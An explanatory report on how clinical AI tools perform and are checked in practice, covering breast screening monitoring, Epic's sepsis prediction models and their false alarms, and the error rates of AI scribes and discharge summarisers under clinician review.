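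A better tool would ease the conflict. Taib's team advises AI companies to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms, but to do so without adding marks. In their experiment, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Makers of computer-aided detection software did add marks, accepting thousands of false ones to catch one more cancer. Moving the threshold can't reduce both missed cancers and false marks, so companies can follow this advice only by making their software more accurate.

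Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that the bar for getting started is "rather low", since it mostly means connecting the software to existing IT systems. It is harder to tell whether the AI keeps working. During the trial, the Malmö unit checked that its recall rate did not fall below the earlier average of 2.1%, because a drop could have been an early sign of missed cancers. Recall rates are available within weeks, while interval cancers take two years or more to count. A programme that screens 50,000 women a year would expect about 78 interval cancers at MASAI's rate. A 20% rise would add 16, but chance alone commonly shifts a count of that size by about 9 either way. One programme could go years without being sure that its AI had got worse, so programmes that use the same software need to pool their figures.

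## Sepsis alerts: false alarms, missed cases and local testing

Sepsis usually appears within hours or days of a patient's arrival, so a hospital can find out in a few months how well a warning tool works on its own patients, whereas a breast screening programme has to wait two years or more to count the cancers it missed. Even so, hundreds of American hospitals adopted one company's sepsis tool before independent researchers had tested it properly.

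In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, which they need to start early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. About a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis. It is hard to recognise at first, because fever, a fast pulse and confusion have many other causes. Staff cannot watch every patient continuously, but software can check all their records every few minutes. A correct warning would be valuable even if it came only an hour or two before doctors noticed the sepsis.

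### From record to alert

Epic Systems, the biggest supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a form of logistic regression. It multiplies each item it uses from the record, such as a temperature, a laboratory result or a drug order, by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic fitted the weights to data from three health care organisations.

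The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold that each hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital picked 6.

### The 2021 test in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores from 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The study excluded units where staff were already receiving the alerts, so its figures count patients whose score reached 6 rather than alerts that staff read.

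| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases (67%). Its positive predictive value was 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. False alarms were bound to outnumber true ones because sepsis is uncommon, but the model also distinguished poorly between patients with and without it. An alert raised a patient's probability of sepsis only from 7% to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it only to 5%.

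Researchers usually summarise this ability to separate patients as the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

For most of the 843 correct alerts, clinicians had already given the patient antibiotics in time. Only 183 alerts, or 2.6% of all alerts, were for patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, so the model could have corrected at most 183 decisions.

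### Weighing true alerts against false ones

Whether eight alerts per case is too many depends on the harm of missing a case and the cost of responding to a false alarm. Decision analysts compare the two using a threshold probability, which is the lowest chance of sepsis at which a clinician would consider a patient worth evaluating. (The score that triggers an alert is a separate number.) A clinician who sets this at 10% accepts nine needless evaluations for each useful one, so a false alarm costs a ninth of what a true alert is worth. More generally, a false alarm costs the odds of the threshold probability *p*, which gives a formula for the net benefit of the alerts:

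net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

With the Michigan figures:

- at *p* = 10%, net benefit = 0.0219 − 0.1594 × 0.111 = 0.0042
- at *p* = 15%, net benefit = 0.0219 − 0.1594 × 0.176 = −0.0062

For a clinician with a 10% threshold for acting, the alerts are as useful as finding about four cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The benefit falls to zero at a threshold of 12%, which is the alerts' positive predictive value, so a clinician with a 15% threshold would be better off without them.

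This calculation counts the alerts for all 843 cases as useful. If only the alerts for the 183 patients treated late count as useful and the rest count as interruptions, the net benefit is positive only at thresholds below 2.6%. A clinician would have to accept 37 fruitless evaluations for each patient who might benefit from the alert.

### A model that learned from doctors' suspicions

In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom interviewed Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, who said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. The company had defined sepsis differently. It counted a past patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and it set onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work.

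A model fitted to those labels learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis. If doctors never recognised a patient's sepsis, the training data would record that patient as not having it. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already acted. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the label the model is meant to predict.

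Kamran and colleagues recalculated the model's performance after removing the scores that came too late to help. They used data from 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
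| Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the rate of sepsis among all the patients, so an alert at that stage did not help clinicians identify patients with sepsis. This stage matters most because clinicians usually act early. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, they had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

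The drop may be partly due to how little data a record contains in the first hours, which would handicap any early warning tool. But doctors who have not yet thought of sepsis need the alert most, and the model could not help them. The fault would have been hard to find by reviewing cases one at a time, because an alert on a patient who really has sepsis looks correct, and only comparing times across many patients shows that it came too late.

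Epic disputed the 2021 findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Some evidence also suggests that the first version helped. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which patients whose physicians received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. Perhaps an alert that adds no new information can still prompt a busy doctor to act on a suspicion.

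### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the ones before it, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a research definition of sepsis that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

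Wong, who was lead author of the 2021 study, also led the largest test of the new model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four health systems, all of which had retrained the model on local data. For each system, the researchers set the threshold at the score that caught 60% of cases.

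| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median head start on clinicians | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The new model did better than the first version in all four systems, where the older model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers used only scores from before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis. Epic seems to have largely fixed the first version's worst fault.

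The repair may be incomplete. At Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area, Dutta and colleagues also found that the model was just as accurate before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture. But its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The AUC also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis.

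The four health systems needed very different thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The model worked better where most sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and worse in referral hospitals with complicated patients. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports a similar pattern for the first version across nine hospitals. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis had no usable score because they became ill within an hour of arrival, and the model needs a blood count to make reliable predictions that early.

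### How many alerts a nurse sees

The positive predictive values in the table count each patient once, but the model scores a patient every 15 minutes and can raise many alerts during one stay. When Wong and colleagues counted individual scores above the threshold, only one in every 21 to 35 was followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared counting by patient with counting by prediction for 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area. Counted by patient, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and raised 6 false alerts for each true one. Counted by prediction, it had an AUC of 0.62 and raised 24 false alerts for each true one. The patient-level method uses a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any false alerts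 that the same patient set off earlier. Staff receive alerts one at a time, so the prediction-level count is closer to their experience.

A nurse who dismissed all of those alerts would be right 24 times out of 25, so alert fatigue is hard to cure by telling staff to pay attention. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might reasonably balance finding cases against tiring staff. At Mass General Brigham, the second version did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

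Hospitals often try to reduce the burden by muting repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour pause substantially cut the number of alerts, and they recommend the practice. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. An early false alarm can mute a correct alert a few hours later, and a hospital that counts only the alerts it has avoided won't notice.

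### Epic's answer

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. An Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies tested first-generation models, that hospitals can now adapt the sepsis model to their own patients, and that the company already advises them to test and customise its tools.

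The first point is fair, since the researchers' search ended in August 2025, before the large 2026 evaluations. Local tuning is probably useful too, but it hasn't removed the false alarms. At the hospitals Tuttle's team studied, which used the model without retraining it, its positive predictive value was 14.5%, within the range at the four health systems that did retrain it. Epic also advises its customers to do the testing themselves, and a small hospital may have nobody who can.

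Epic gave a similar answer about a separate model for children. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of 166,943 visits to eight emergency departments in New York, in which the model caught 36% of 189 cases and only 3% of its alerts were correct. Among Black children, it caught 22% of cases. The article notes that 99% of children without an alert did not have sepsis, but software that never raised an alert would have done at least as well by that measure, because sepsis affected only about one child in 900. The researchers warned that hospitals relying on the model could have a false sense of security.

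Epic replied that the study had used different criteria for sepsis and that each hospital configures the model for itself. It also pointed to better results at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, where an alert prompted staff to call a "sepsis huddle", a quick meeting about the patient. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that the model was less accurate there than the vendor had reported, but that children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner than before. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

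### Alerts with someone to answer them

Hospitals have had more encouraging results when they designed the response to alerts along with the software. The best-known example is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* explains that the designers of TREWS used feedback from clinicians and made the version at one hospital wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. This gives up some warning time to avoid false alarms. The alert opens a page where the clinician records an evaluation. Across five hospitals and 469,419 patient encounters, the system raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The system's sensitivity was 82%.

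These numbers are much better than those for Epic's first model, but the clinicians who made the diagnoses had seen the alerts, which could have raised the share confirmed. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, reports that in a separate study by Adams and colleagues, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The study did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response, so doctors may have responded fastest to the clearest cases, or on quieter shifts when patients got better care anyway. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, credits much of TREWS's success to clinicians' involvement in its design, but cautions that TREWS differs from Epic's model in too many ways for one cause to explain the gap.

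Duke University Hospital built its Sepsis Watch system after earlier alerts had exhausted staff without improving outcomes. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe how it works in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. The software sends its results to rapid response nurses instead of interrupting the emergency doctors. These nurses already travel around the hospital to help deteriorating patients. A nurse reviews each patient the software flags and phones the emergency physician about anyone who has sepsis or is at high risk. The senior physician must confirm the diagnosis independently before the nurse moves the patient to the treatment list. The software then tracks whether staff have completed the recommended steps at three and six hours.

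Sepsis Watch uses clinicians' actions as inputs, including antibiotics and lactate tests, just as Epic's first model used antibiotics. This is less of a flaw at Duke because the system also reminds staff about follow-up treatment. Before its introduction, patients there often received the first parts of their treatment but not the follow-up, so the reminders are useful even if a doctor recognised the sepsis first. Sendak and colleagues reported on how the hospital introduced the system, not on whether fewer patients died.

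Nurses can also screen out false alarms before they reach doctors. When another sepsis model, COMPOSER, raised an alert, a nurse decided whether to escalate it to a physician. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that nurses escalated about 55% of alerts. Patients were more likely to receive timely antibiotics when the nurse notified a physician.

How staff respond to an alert may matter as much as the model's accuracy. RWJBarnabas Health, a group of 11 hospitals in New Jersey, connected a different Epic score, the Deterioration Index, directly to its rapid response teams. *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the teams were then involved in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, and that mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence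 (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, rightly calls this an association, because other changes in care could have contributed.

Comparing sepsis mortality before and after a hospital introduces alerts can also overstate their benefit, because the alerts may lead doctors to diagnose milder cases that they used to miss. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 cases a year and 20 of the patients die. If alerts add 25 milder cases and all 25 patients survive, mortality falls from 20% to 16% although the same number of people died. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about a study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model.

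Randomised comparisons avoid that problem, but they are rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review, describes one in Thailand, where 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with machine learning alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that the alerts speed up treatment, but it is not enough by itself to establish that they reduce deaths.

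### Testing and monitoring a tool locally

A hospital can test a sepsis model before anyone relies on it by running a silent trial, in which the software scores current patients but clinicians do not see the results. Researchers can then compare the scores with what happened to the patients, knowing that the alerts did not influence their care. Tuttle's team had 1,049 sepsis cases to study after only 11 weeks.

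A silent trial also lets a hospital calculate the workload before choosing a threshold. Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity at Mass General Brigham. It caught 82% of cases, with a positive predictive value of 11%, but flagged 21% of all patients. Over the 168 days of the study, that was about 250 patients a day, or 28 per hospital. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each, an average hospital would need more than four and a half hours of nursing time a day to find about three cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on what the nurses would otherwise be doing. In their net benefit analysis, Dutta and colleagues found the model useful only at low threshold probabilities, where a false alarm does little harm.

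Raising the threshold would reduce the work, but it would mean more missed cases and some later warnings. Epic made the point about delay to Becker's Hospital Review when defending the first version against criticism that its alerts came late. The hospital therefore has to decide who will respond before it can choose a sensible threshold. A dedicated nurse with time to check 28 patients can use a lower threshold than an emergency physician who is already looking after 15 or 20.

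A model's accuracy is harder to measure after its alerts go live. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient whose organ damage has another cause, the false alarm can count as a correct prediction. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated doesn't count as a missed case. Wong and colleagues checked whether alerts were inflating the number of sepsis cases by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new model's introduction, and found no significant change. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

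Hospitals can watch for drift by tracking the alert rate, the share of alerts that lead to treatment, and the model's accuracy over time. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week and saw no decline, but their study lasted less than six months. To find missed cases, someone also has to read a sample of records from patients who never triggered an alert.

The software can also stop working. Sepsis Watch was available 99.34% of the time during its six-month pilot, so it was down for about 29 hours. Sendak and colleagues built a separate tool to monitor the software's connection to the patient records, because a nurse looking at an empty list can't otherwise tell a quiet shift from a broken data feed.

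## AI-written clinical notes checked by the clinician

A clinical note is harder to check afterwards than a sepsis score, which a hospital can compare with what later happened to the patient. The note is often the only lasting account of a consultation, and the next doctor reads it as fact. If an AI tool drafts the note and gets a dose wrong, the clinician who signs it may be the only person able to notice.

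### From conversation to draft

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes one used at Stanford. The doctor records the conversation on a phone. Within minutes after the recording ends, the software fills in the note's sections on the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The doctor can edit the text, and a separate entry states that a clinician has reviewed it.

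An AI scribe uses speech recognition to turn the audio into a transcript, and a language model to turn the transcript into a note. Note Buddy, a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built for its own clinics, also identifies who spoke each word and in which language, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. A doctor who doubts a sentence in the note can't always go back to the recording. Nabla, a commercial scribe, for example, stores no audio, according to Syfrah's copy of a trial registry entry.

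A summariser starts from documents instead of speech. It uses a language model to condense notes from a patient's record, for example into a discharge summary, which the patient's other doctors read to learn what happened in hospital.

Each step can add errors. Most examples in the table come from two studies. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked doctors at the University of California, Davis to rate draft notes of their own consultations. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes. The last row comes from Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a summary of research on Epic's record summariser.

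| Step | Possible error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech | A similar word replaces the right one | Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth |
| Identifying people | A fact ends up with the wrong person | The draft listed a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's |
| Condensing the transcript | Omission | The draft left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed |
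| Interpreting what people meant | A plan or a withdrawn idea becomes a fact | The doctor rejected a thumb splint in the next breath, but the note had it as applied |
| Writing the note | Hallucination | A telephone consultation produced physical examination findings |
| Choosing documents to summarise | Relevant notes never reach the model | The summariser drew on an average of 5.8% of a patient's notes |

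The doctor sees only the finished draft, so working out which step caused an error is partly guesswork. Some errors begin with a misheard word ("do" and "don't" sound alike), but others have a different cause. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, gives the example of a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein and was described in the draft as a vegetarian.

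The scribes that Fox and colleagues tested sometimes filled gaps with invented details. When one patient's name was inaudible, the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording didn't capture the patient's answer to a question about allergies, and the draft listed an aspirin allergy. A later doctor might therefore have withheld aspirin, a standard early treatment for a heart attack.

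### How often the drafts are wrong

In Taylor's study, 31 volunteer doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They rated 356 of the drafts and found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that didn't belong or had the wrong source in 9.3%. They also rated the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, on a scale from 0 to 5. In 337 drafts (94.7%), no error scored above 3. The other 19 had at least one error that scored 4 or 5, such as a wrong drug dose in the plan or a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it.

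Fox and colleagues put 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through the three scribes and got 565 notes. AI models proposed thousands of possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. The 618 findings that were not refuted came from 177 notes, or 31% of the total. Two physicians checked separate samples of these findings and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and having one might have prevented some of the invented details. Leaving out invented names, sexes and dates lowers the share of notes with findings to 25%.

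The rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. For a fifth of the notes, the researchers gave the same model the same evidence but told it to keep any finding a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, instead of refuting findings wherever possible. The share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%. A vendor's error rate therefore means little unless the vendor also explains how it counted errors.

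Clinicians also make mistakes in notes, so AI drafts should be compared with theirs. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study by the US veterans' health service in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. For the chest pain case, the medical reference service epocrates gives average scores of 42.2 for clinicians and 34.8 for the scribes. The researchers deliberately made the recordings hard for the software. According to NEJM Clinician, two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks.

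But the clinicians were also working in unusual conditions, because they wrote from a recording rather than at the end of a busy clinic. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from real outpatient appointments and found the opposite, with the AI notes averaging 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate but less thorough. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, and raters often disagree about what makes a good note. Still, both results could be right if clinicians write better notes than the software when they concentrate but leave things out when they are hurried.

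### Why omissions are harder to spot

A doctor who remembers the visit may notice an invented sentence when reading the draft. Omissions are harder to catch, because the doctor has to recall what mattered in the conversation and then check the draft for each item. A note can be smooth and well organised even when something is missing.

Software also has difficulty spotting omissions. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox's team tested AI models as checkers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling clean notes from notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when content was missing. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method still caught only 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly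 flagged 6% of the clean ones.

A clinician could borrow the method by jotting down the diagnosis, drug changes and next steps before opening the draft. Taylor's survey asked doctors whether the draft left out anything they would have included, and omissions were the error they reported most often. This suggests that doctors can find omissions when asked to look. No one compared these drafts with a transcript, though, so the 18% doesn't include omitted details that the doctors had also forgotten.

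### Editing rates as a measure of review

Hospitals cannot easily observe doctors reading AI-written drafts, but software can count the words doctors change. Taylor's team obtained these counts for 960 notes. Doctors seem to have viewed the typical draft favourably, since half of the notes had no more than 9% of their words changed. They left 143 of the 960 notes (14.9%) unedited.

If editing were unrelated to error, the share of notes that doctors filed untouched with a significant error would be:

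(19 ÷ 356) × (143 ÷ 960) = 0.053 × 0.149 = 0.008

That is about 8 notes in every 1,000, or 60 of the 7,545 notes in the two-month pilot.

The true figure could be lower, because doctors who read the drafts properly will tend to edit the bad ones and leave the good ones alone. It would be zero if doctors had read every unedited draft and found nothing seriously wrong. It could also be higher, because a doctor who is running late may file a note without reading it, and some visits may be both hard to summarise and so tiring that the doctor skips the check. The 19 drafts may also be an undercount, because doctors judged their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later. The ratings and the editing counts came from different samples of notes by volunteers, who may review more carefully than their colleagues.

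Another reason editing is a poor measure of error is that clinicians can heavily edit drafts they consider good. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in the notes with editing data. Judged by editing rates alone, these drafts would rank among the worst. The specialists were probably adjusting them to their own style or adding specialist detail.

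*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines the edits 73 clinicians made to 200 AI-drafted notes. Most of the edits concerned clinical facts: 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, and 27% involved drugs. In one note, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "Keppra one pump BID" (twice a day) to "Keppra 500 mg BID". Only 7% of the edits concerned tone or how certain the text sounded. The researchers sampled only edited notes and couldn't count the errors that clinicians had left in.

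### Errors that survive editing

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted in October, reports a trial that counted errors in discharge documents. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to either standard template documents or documents drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

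Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI-written drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded incorrectly. An abbreviation such as "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and the wrong expansion reads as naturally as the right one. A doctor who already knows what the abbreviation meant may not notice the error.

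None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the researchers judged seriously consequential. That is reassuring, but with only 58 AI-drafted documents, the true rate of documents with such discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood their instructions equally well in both groups.

These catch rates can extend the calculation from Taylor's data, which covered only untouched notes. About 53 drafts per 1,000 had a significant error, and if doctors were equally likely to edit drafts with and without such errors, they edited 45 of those. The table shows how many errors would remain if doctors caught them as often as they caught unsupported additions, or only as often as they caught wrong abbreviations.

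| Per 1,000 AI drafts | Doctors catch 18 of 22 | Doctors catch 6 of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Filed untouched with a significant error | 8 | 8 |
| Edited, but with the error still there | 8 | 33 |
| Total | 16 | 41 |

This is only an illustration, because it combines data from two hospitals and the missed abbreviations were not serious errors. But it shows that most remaining errors could be in notes a doctor has edited. Yesil advises hospitals to compare the original drafts with the final records and look for errors doctors missed, instead of measuring how much doctors changed.

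### A reviewer who wasn't in the room

The doctor who signs an AI scribe's note has just had the conversation it describes, but someone who checks an AI summary of a hospital stay may never have met the patient, or may have taken over the case the day before. That reviewer can verify a statement only by finding it in the record, which is the reading the summary was supposed to save.

In 2025, a healthy London man was invited to an eye screening because an AI-written summary falsely said he had diabetes. His GP practice used Annie, a tool made by Anima Health, to suggest codes and summaries for incoming documents, according to *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025).

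The practice required a person to review every document. The staff member reviewing this one noticed the mistakes and began correcting them, but got distracted and saved the original version. The software could have guarded against this, for example by refusing to file a draft once someone had started to correct it. When a nurse later questioned the diagnosis, the patient could tell her that he wasn't diabetic, but an older or more confused patient might not have been able to. A watchdog quoted in The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* also warns that errors may persist if patients don't catch them.

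Hospital doctors have had better experiences with summarisers. At Stanford, a tool called MedAgentBrief emailed draft summaries to 11 hospital physicians every night for ten weeks. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the physicians used the drafts for 57% of 384 discharges. They rated 100 summaries and judged that about 88% had no potential for harm. Hallucinations appeared in 2% of summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%, so Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) is only partly right to describe errors as rare.

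The Stanford researchers argue that physicians could identify the omissions during review. But the omission figures came from the physicians who reviewed the summaries, so the data would not include any omissions they missed.

A person summarizing a long hospital stay also has to work through a long record and may miss things. Stony Brook University researchers compared AI and human summaries of 60 stays lasting 7 to 21 days. Physician reviewers preferred the AI version in 95% of cases and found fewer omissions in it, according to UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries*. Both kinds of summary contained errors, with no significant difference in how harmful they seemed.

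Other comparisons are less favourable. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones AI had written. The AI summaries were more concise and about as correct, but less complete. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the AI version in 85% of cases and the physician's version in 96%. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* found similar overall quality across 100 cases, but more errors in the AI text. The Stony Brook tool may have done better because clinicians helped design it, or because people need the most help with very long records.

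*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a study at NYU Langone Health in New York in which junior doctors edited AI-written and physician-written draft summaries for 100 admissions. They changed less of the AI drafts, and senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as AI drafts. The polished writing may have made the junior doctors less careful, or the AI drafts may have had less clumsy prose to fix.

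The Epic summariser in Yesil Science's report shows how large the checking task can be. Researchers divided 671 summaries into 40,452 statements, about 60 per summary, and an automated detector flagged 11.8% of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. The detector's final test covered only five summaries, and its labels differed from physicians' labels on 3% of statements, so the true rate could be a few points higher or lower. Even so, 46% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the summaries with little verification.

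A summary that draws on 5.8% of a patient's notes may be less incomplete than it sounds. Fox and colleagues cite research showing that 54–78% of the text in successive hospital notes is duplicated, so a summariser could skip many notes without losing much. But a reviewer who reads only the summary can't tell whether the skipped notes were repetitive or important.

### Whether the time saved survives careful checking

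The best evidence on time comes from a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that 238 physicians in 14 specialties worked for two months with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, with Nabla or without a scribe. Those who had a scribe used it in about a third of visits. Nabla reduced writing time per note by 9.5% compared with having no scribe, while DAX's 1.7% reduction could easily be due to chance. Users of both scribes reported somewhat less burnout. They also said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most commonly omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

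Savings were also modest in a study of several US health systems. The review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* puts the reduction at 13.4 minutes of work on electronic records per eight hours of scheduled patient time. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time, that is about 40 seconds per patient. RheumNow reports that work on records outside normal hours did not change significantly.

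These savings already include whatever checking the doctors did. If that checking was thorough, the 40 seconds are a real gain. But if doctors were filing one note in seven unedited, as in Taylor's sample, spending another 40 seconds checking each note would erase the saving. We can't tell from time logs which was the case. In a programme that I.M. Matters (2025) describes, clinicians' after-hours work was 32% above its earlier level on day 10 and 42% below it by day 50. They had probably learned to use the scribe better, but they may also have started checking less.

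Checking a summary takes more time. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each of 60 statements would need five minutes, and finding each one in the record would take much longer. At Stanford, the average saving was 2.9 minutes per discharge summary, which was not statistically significant, though nearly a third of the physicians believed they were saving more than 15 minutes.

Review can also remove useful material. JUCM reports on a Korean study in which emergency doctors wrote discharge notes by hand and then edited AI drafts. On a five-point scale, the doctors' edits lowered the drafts' average completeness from 4.34 to 4.23, which was still higher than the 4.03 for the handwritten notes.

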